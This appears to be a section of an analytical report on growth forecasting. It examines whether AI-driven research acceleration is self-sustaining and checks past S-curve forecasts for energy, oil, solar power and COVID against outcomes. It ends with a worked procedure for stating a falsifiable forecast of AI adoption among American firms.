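By 2026 researchers could begin to measure the feedback. They first had to agree on what they were looking for, since, as METR (2026) notes, people use the term "recursive self-improvement" with very different definitions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore examine a narrower question: would AI progress keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing? In their model, it would if the product of three quantities is above 1:

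(return to research) × (response of research to AI) × (response of AI to better software) > 1

If the product is below 1, progress slows unless people or compute are added. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential. Forethought's threshold is a special case in which AI does all the research and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research done. The second and third quantities then multiply to 1, so only the return to research matters.

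#### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return to research of 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of software efficiency rises by 1. The product therefore passes 1 when each extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the product to reach 1.

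The actual gain seems to be smaller. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, although they expect the gain per point to be rising.

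Their conclusion is more fragile than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because estimates of software progress vary widely. The table gives the recalculated threshold for other estimates they list, still assuming research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
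| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. But the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. The 9% figure also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with another model's index score.

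A second method supports the cautious view. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the gain per index point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even if that number is 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15%. No laboratory publishes this share, but it is probably still well below half.

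#### What the companies report

The most striking evidence comes from the AI companies, which measured it themselves:

| Company | Self-reported measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025 |
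| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI can write long programs that contribute no discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures inputs rather than results, although a company would hardly move so much compute to a use it considered worthless. The figure also means that research effort has recently been growing much faster than before. If software efficiency hasn't improved correspondingly faster, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher. The measurement of research decisions comes closest to what the model requires, but Anthropic, which built Claude, made the comparison.

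Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor alone and that this outcome is not inevitable. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus says that even this makes too much of the data, because he thinks the company has shown only faster coding under human control. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

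Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* goes further and predicts that friction will turn the loop into an early S-curve, because adding more agents and compute to a problem increases repetition and waste. The curve would then bend even without a fixed ceiling. This would resemble the case in the first table where *a* is below 1, in which AI raises its own limit, but by less and less relative to its size.

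Forecasters disagree about how long that will last. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware and software, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the others, because even if AIs could build their successors unaided, each generation could take longer to build than the last if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

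## Checking S-curve forecasts against what happened

Forecasters have fitted S-curves to oil, energy use and product sales since the 1950s, and many of their predictions can now be checked, unlike forecasts for 2028.

### The energy forecasts of 1979

Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried their substitution model on about 300 cases, from the world's energy supply to individual countries' electric utilities, and reported a consistently good fit. They also extended the world curves by fifty years. The table compares their main predictions with BP's energy statistics, which the Energy Institute now publishes.

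| Energy source | Forecast in 1979 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | A fairly rapid phase-out | About 27% of the market in 1980 and 26% in 2023 |
| Natural gas | An important role for 50 years | Up from about 19% to 23%, well below the model's curve |
| Nuclear | 6% in 2000, or 10% on a more optimistic view | About 6% in 2000, then down to about 4% |
| Solar, geothermal and fusion | A negligible role for 50 years | Right for about 40 years, but solar had passed 2% by 2023 |

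Marchetti and Nakicenovic's forecast of nuclear power's share in 2000 was right, but they couldn't determine the curve's slope from the data, so they chose a value they considered prudent. They called nuclear power the weakest point of their predictions. On a logistic curve, its share would have kept rising after 2000.

The coal forecast failed badly even though it was based on more than a century of data. A forecast that coal would keep its 1980 share would have been off by about one percentage point in 2023.

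Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought that politics and prices had little effect on the rate of substitution. Oil had displaced coal while coal was still plentiful, and earlier price changes hadn't altered the trend, so they doubted that the 1973 oil shock would alter it. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil disputed this in 2000. He argued that people can influence the system and that after 1973 "many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale", according to *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024). For example, expensive oil gave power companies a reason to keep burning coal, and China later used coal to industrialise.

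The events after 1973 can't fully explain the deviations from the curves, because Modis traces the first ones to the mid-1960s. Supporters of the model expected the data to return to the curves, and the institute where Marchetti worked was still using the model unchanged in 2002. Even Modis now calls the old picture "unquestionably no longer valid".

### Repairing the model

Modis tried to save the method by combining energy sources until their shares followed straight lines again. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024), which uses data to 2017, groups coal with oil, and natural gas with hydroelectric power. His other paper, which uses data to 2020, keeps coal with oil but separates gas from hydroelectric power. International Futures' *Energy Forecasts* describes a third logistic forecast, made by Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka in 1996. The table shows the three forecasts of each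 source's share in 2050.

| Forecast | Coal | Oil | Gas | Nuclear | Hydroelectric | Other renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% | – | – |
| Modis, data to 2017 | 27% | 29% | 28% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Modis, data to 2020 | 15% | 15% | 31% | 4% | 7% | 28% |

Modis's forecast for renewables rose from 5% to 28% with only three more years of data, but the growth rate hardly changed. In both papers, the logit of the renewables' share rises by 0.05 to 0.06 a year. The starting levels differ, at 1.2% for 2020 in one paper and 7% for 2022 in the other. BP had restated its data in the meantime, and Modis says this produced significantly different results. A change in how statisticians count energy can therefore affect a forecast more than the curve itself does.

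Modis also looked for groupings of energy sources that gave straight lines, so the lines he found are weak evidence for the model. He put coal with oil because both pollute heavily. Devezas and colleagues had instead put oil with gas because companies extract and transport them in similar ways, and both choices are reasonable.

Modis also fitted a logistic curve to the world's total energy use. With data to 2017, the midpoint was 1997, give or take three years at 90% confidence. It moved to 2005, well outside that range, when the curve was fitted to data to 2020. The second curve gives 620 exajoules for 2025, but the world had already reached that level in 2023, according to the Energy Institute. Modis took his margins of error from look-up tables he had made with Debecker, which don't allow for the curve being wrong.

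### Oil and fracking

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. He used a bell-shaped curve, which is what yearly production looks like when the running total follows an S-curve. American production did peak in 1970, but world production kept growing. Sandberg and colleagues collected later forecasts of an imminent world peak and found that they had failed fairly consistently, even though the data were good and oil is finite. The amount of oil that companies can profitably extract depends on prices and technology, so it can grow even though the amount in the ground may be fixed.

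Even Hubbert's successful forecast of American oil production later failed. Production followed a bell-shaped curve until about 2008, when companies began to extract large amounts of oil by fracking, which breaks up rock with high-pressure fluid. Output eventually passed the 1970 peak.

Modis treated fracking as a new species with its own S-curve. His data ended in April 2018 and covered about 30% of the fitted curve, which put the peak in early 2021. Adding conventional oil, he forecast 4.1 billion barrels for 2020, which was almost exactly right, but only because the pandemic cut production that year. For 2025 he forecast 2.9 billion barrels, but American companies produced about 5 billion. He was right that a new technology needs its own curve, but he put the peak of that curve too early.

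### Modis's own scorecard

One of Modis's successful forecasts was for the VAX 11/750, a minicomputer made by Digital Equipment. In 1985 he fitted an S-curve to its cumulative sales and concluded that the product was near the end of its life. The marketing staff disagreed and told him about their plans to advertise and repackage it. By his account, sales over the next three years matched his forecast. The conditions were close to ideal because he was counting a single, unchanging product late in its growth.

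Modis has also revisited his forecast that the next major milestone in history would come around 2033. In Modis (2025), *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he assumes that all the major milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the years until the next one:

ΔC = I/ΔT

ΔC is the added complexity, ΔT is the wait for the next milestone, and I is a constant, close to 1 in his units. He fits a bell-shaped curve to ΔC and uses it to calculate future waits.

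He now says the milestone came in 2023, with the emergence of AI. If so, the logistic forecast was ten years off, which was still closer than the exponential trend.

Modis named no result that would count against his curve. After the milestone came ten years earlier than he had forecast, he refitted the curve and wrote that AI seemed to reinforce his earlier conclusion that complexity was at its peak. On the new curve, AI has a change in complexity (ΔC) of 0.035, so the next milestone should come about 29 years later (1/0.035), in 2052.

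### Forecasts that levelled off too soon

For years, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly additions of solar power levelling off, while actual additions kept growing. The 2010 edition implied about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024. The world passed that level around the start of 2015 and had roughly ten times as much in 2024.

The IEA calls its solar projections scenarios rather than forecasts, because they assume that governments do little beyond the policies they have already announced. The projections also underestimated how fast solar panels would become cheaper. As factories made more panels, prices fell and new markets opened up, so growth itself raised the level at which the market would saturate. Growth in additions paused in 2012 and 2018 but resumed both times.

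Early forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar bias. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, infections had reached at least ten times that total. Many such forecasts used a single curve, but infections came in waves. In a subsection of *Forecasting* (2020), Modis shows American cases growing in two separate logistic steps between March and July 2020.

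Forecasters have also missed bends that did happen. After the oil shock of 1973, many of them predicted how much energy the United States would use by the end of the century. According to Berkeley Lab, actual use was lower than almost all of them had thought plausible. They hadn't foreseen that companies and homeowners would respond to high prices by buying more efficient equipment.

### Which growth curve forecasts best?

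Individual successes and failures can't show which curve to use, because anyone can pick the cases that suit them. So several researchers have compared many curves on many data series.

Young (1993), in *Technological Growth Curves*, fitted nine kinds of growth curve to a large collection of series and compared their forecasts. The best curve depended on the data's characteristics, so he proposed using them to choose a curve before fitting one.

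In their 1998 study, Meade and Islam used simulations to show that a good fit is a poor guide to the right model. They sorted 29 models into three classes by how early their growth rate peaks, and found it easier to identify the right class than the best model within it. Combined forecasts from several models tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts.

*Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a 2001 review, concluded that no single model is best for every process, that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is hard to improve on. These findings support using the plain logistic curve for adoption, where the number of potential users is limited, but not for quantities that have no natural maximum.

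*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) tested whether a technology's performance follows an S-curve. The study covered 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. Most didn't follow a single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, so a forecaster could easily have mistaken a flat period for a ceiling. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed. The study measured performance rather than adoption, so in AI it applies more to measures of ability, such as time horizons, than to the number of users.

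### Should a forecaster expect a bend?

In his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people are too quick to predict a bend. He agrees that every exponential must bend eventually, but says it need not do so just when someone analyses it. His examples are the solar scenarios, United Nations projections that kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and the time-horizon ceiling that new AI models soon passed.

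In his view, anyone who predicts a bend in AI progress should explain what will cause it. Epidemiologists can do this because they can estimate how fast a virus spreads and how many people are susceptible. For AI, a forecaster would have to model the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and say where existing models go wrong.

#### Lindy's law

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Suppose that a trend has lasted T years and will last F more. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that is over, T/(T + F), is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that it ends within t more years is then:

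P(F ≤ t) = 1 − T/(T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven more years is 1 − 7/14, or 50%.

This formula is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. With a different exponent α, the chance of ending within t years is 1 − (T/(T + t))^α. The table shows how much the result depends on α, and also includes a trend with the same risk of ending every year.

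| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 12% | 21 years | Infinite |
| Pareto, α = 1 (Alexander) | 22% | 7 years | Infinite |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Constant risk | 25% | 4.9 years | 7 years |

Alexander says that a process continues "on average" for about as long as it already has. But in his distribution, seven years is the median remaining time, and the average is infinite. An average of seven years requires α = 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. He admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

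The starting date matters even more:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1950, when Jin and colleagues' count of AI systems begins | 76 years | 3% |
| 2012, when deep learning won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
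| Early 2024, when METR's faster trend begins | 2.4 years | 45% |

The last row best fits Alexander's rule if the trend is the growth of time horizons. He says we should count time from when the trend last changed shape, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. But the next change could be another speed-up, so even 45% isn't the chance of a plateau.

Lindy's law also assumes that we see the trend at a random moment. People tend to write about trends when they are most striking, which may be near the end of the trend. A researcher could test this by collecting many old growth trends, picking random dates during each one and checking how often the trend ended before it had lasted another two-sevenths of its age on that date. Lindy's law predicts that this would happen 22% of the time.

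#### The critics' reply

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, replies that the shape of the curve matters less than whether forecasters say in advance what would prove them wrong. As an example, he uses the physicist Didier Sornette's log-periodic power law, which Jin and colleagues also fitted to their count of AI systems. Applied to METR's data, it would be:

H(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + D(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

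H is the logarithm of the time horizon, and t_c is the date at which the trend breaks down. The exponent m has to be between 0 and 1 for growth to speed up towards that date, and ω sets the frequency of oscillations that get shorter as the date approaches. A, B, D and φ only adjust the curve to the data. A forecast from this formula is wrong if t_c passes without a break, m falls outside its range or the oscillations don't appear. Runchey promises to drop the hypothesis if a competent fit within a year shows either of the last two failures.

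He concedes that METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters reliably. But he goes too far when he says that METR's exponential has no failure conditions before its forecast date. A fixed doubling time predicts a value for every date, and METR's long-run trend missed badly in early 2026. However, METR hadn't said how large a miss would make it abandon the exponential. Lindy's law also doesn't specify what would count as a failure, since a 22% chance is compatible with either outcome.

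Other critics say that an exponential leaves out a slowdown that everyone knows is coming. A forecaster can meet this objection by giving the exponential forecast an end date.

### A procedure for making or judging a forecast

A forecaster can avoid many of these mistakes by taking six steps, and a reader can use the same steps to judge a forecast.

1. Name the limiting resource and what competes for it. If nothing competes, as with test scores, say what else would slow growth.
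2. Fix the definition of the quantity, the ceiling and the error measure before fitting the curve. Modis's energy forecasts changed greatly when the definitions and groupings did.
3. Calculate an exponential forecast and a no-change forecast for the same date. The no-change forecast would have beaten the S-curve for coal.
4. Hold back the latest data, fit all three forecasts to the rest and compare their errors. With a longer series, repeat this with expanding windows.
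5. Publish a range that covers other plausible ceilings and errors in the data.
6. State which result would reject the curve, and when. Also name the events that would void the forecast.

The share of American firms using AI is a good example because the Census Bureau will keep measuring it. The share was 18% at the end of 2025, 19.8% in early May 2026 and about 22% at the end of July. Logistic curves with ceilings of 25%, 40% and 100%, fitted to the first two figures, all give about 21% for July, and so does an exponential fitted the same way. A forecast of no change gives 19.8%. The growth forecasts were closer to the July figure, but they are too similar for this test to show which curve is best.

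A forecast for July 2028 can. With a ceiling of 40%, the curve through 18% and 22% reaches 32%. If the July 2026 figure was off by one point, the result is 29% or 34%, so a figure well outside those limits would be evidence against the curve. The full forecast then fits in one paragraph:

*At the end of July 2028, about 32% of American firms will report having used AI in the previous two weeks, with a plausible range of 25% to 43%. The limiting resource is firms that have not yet started using AI. The ceiling is 40%, on the assumption that use among the smallest firms, now below 20%, will roughly double. Errors count in percentage points. The exponential forecast is 40% and the no-change forecast is 22%. If the average of the three survey rounds closest to that date is above 36% or below 28%, the curve with a 40% ceiling is wrong. If the Census Bureau changes the question before then, the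 forecast is void.*
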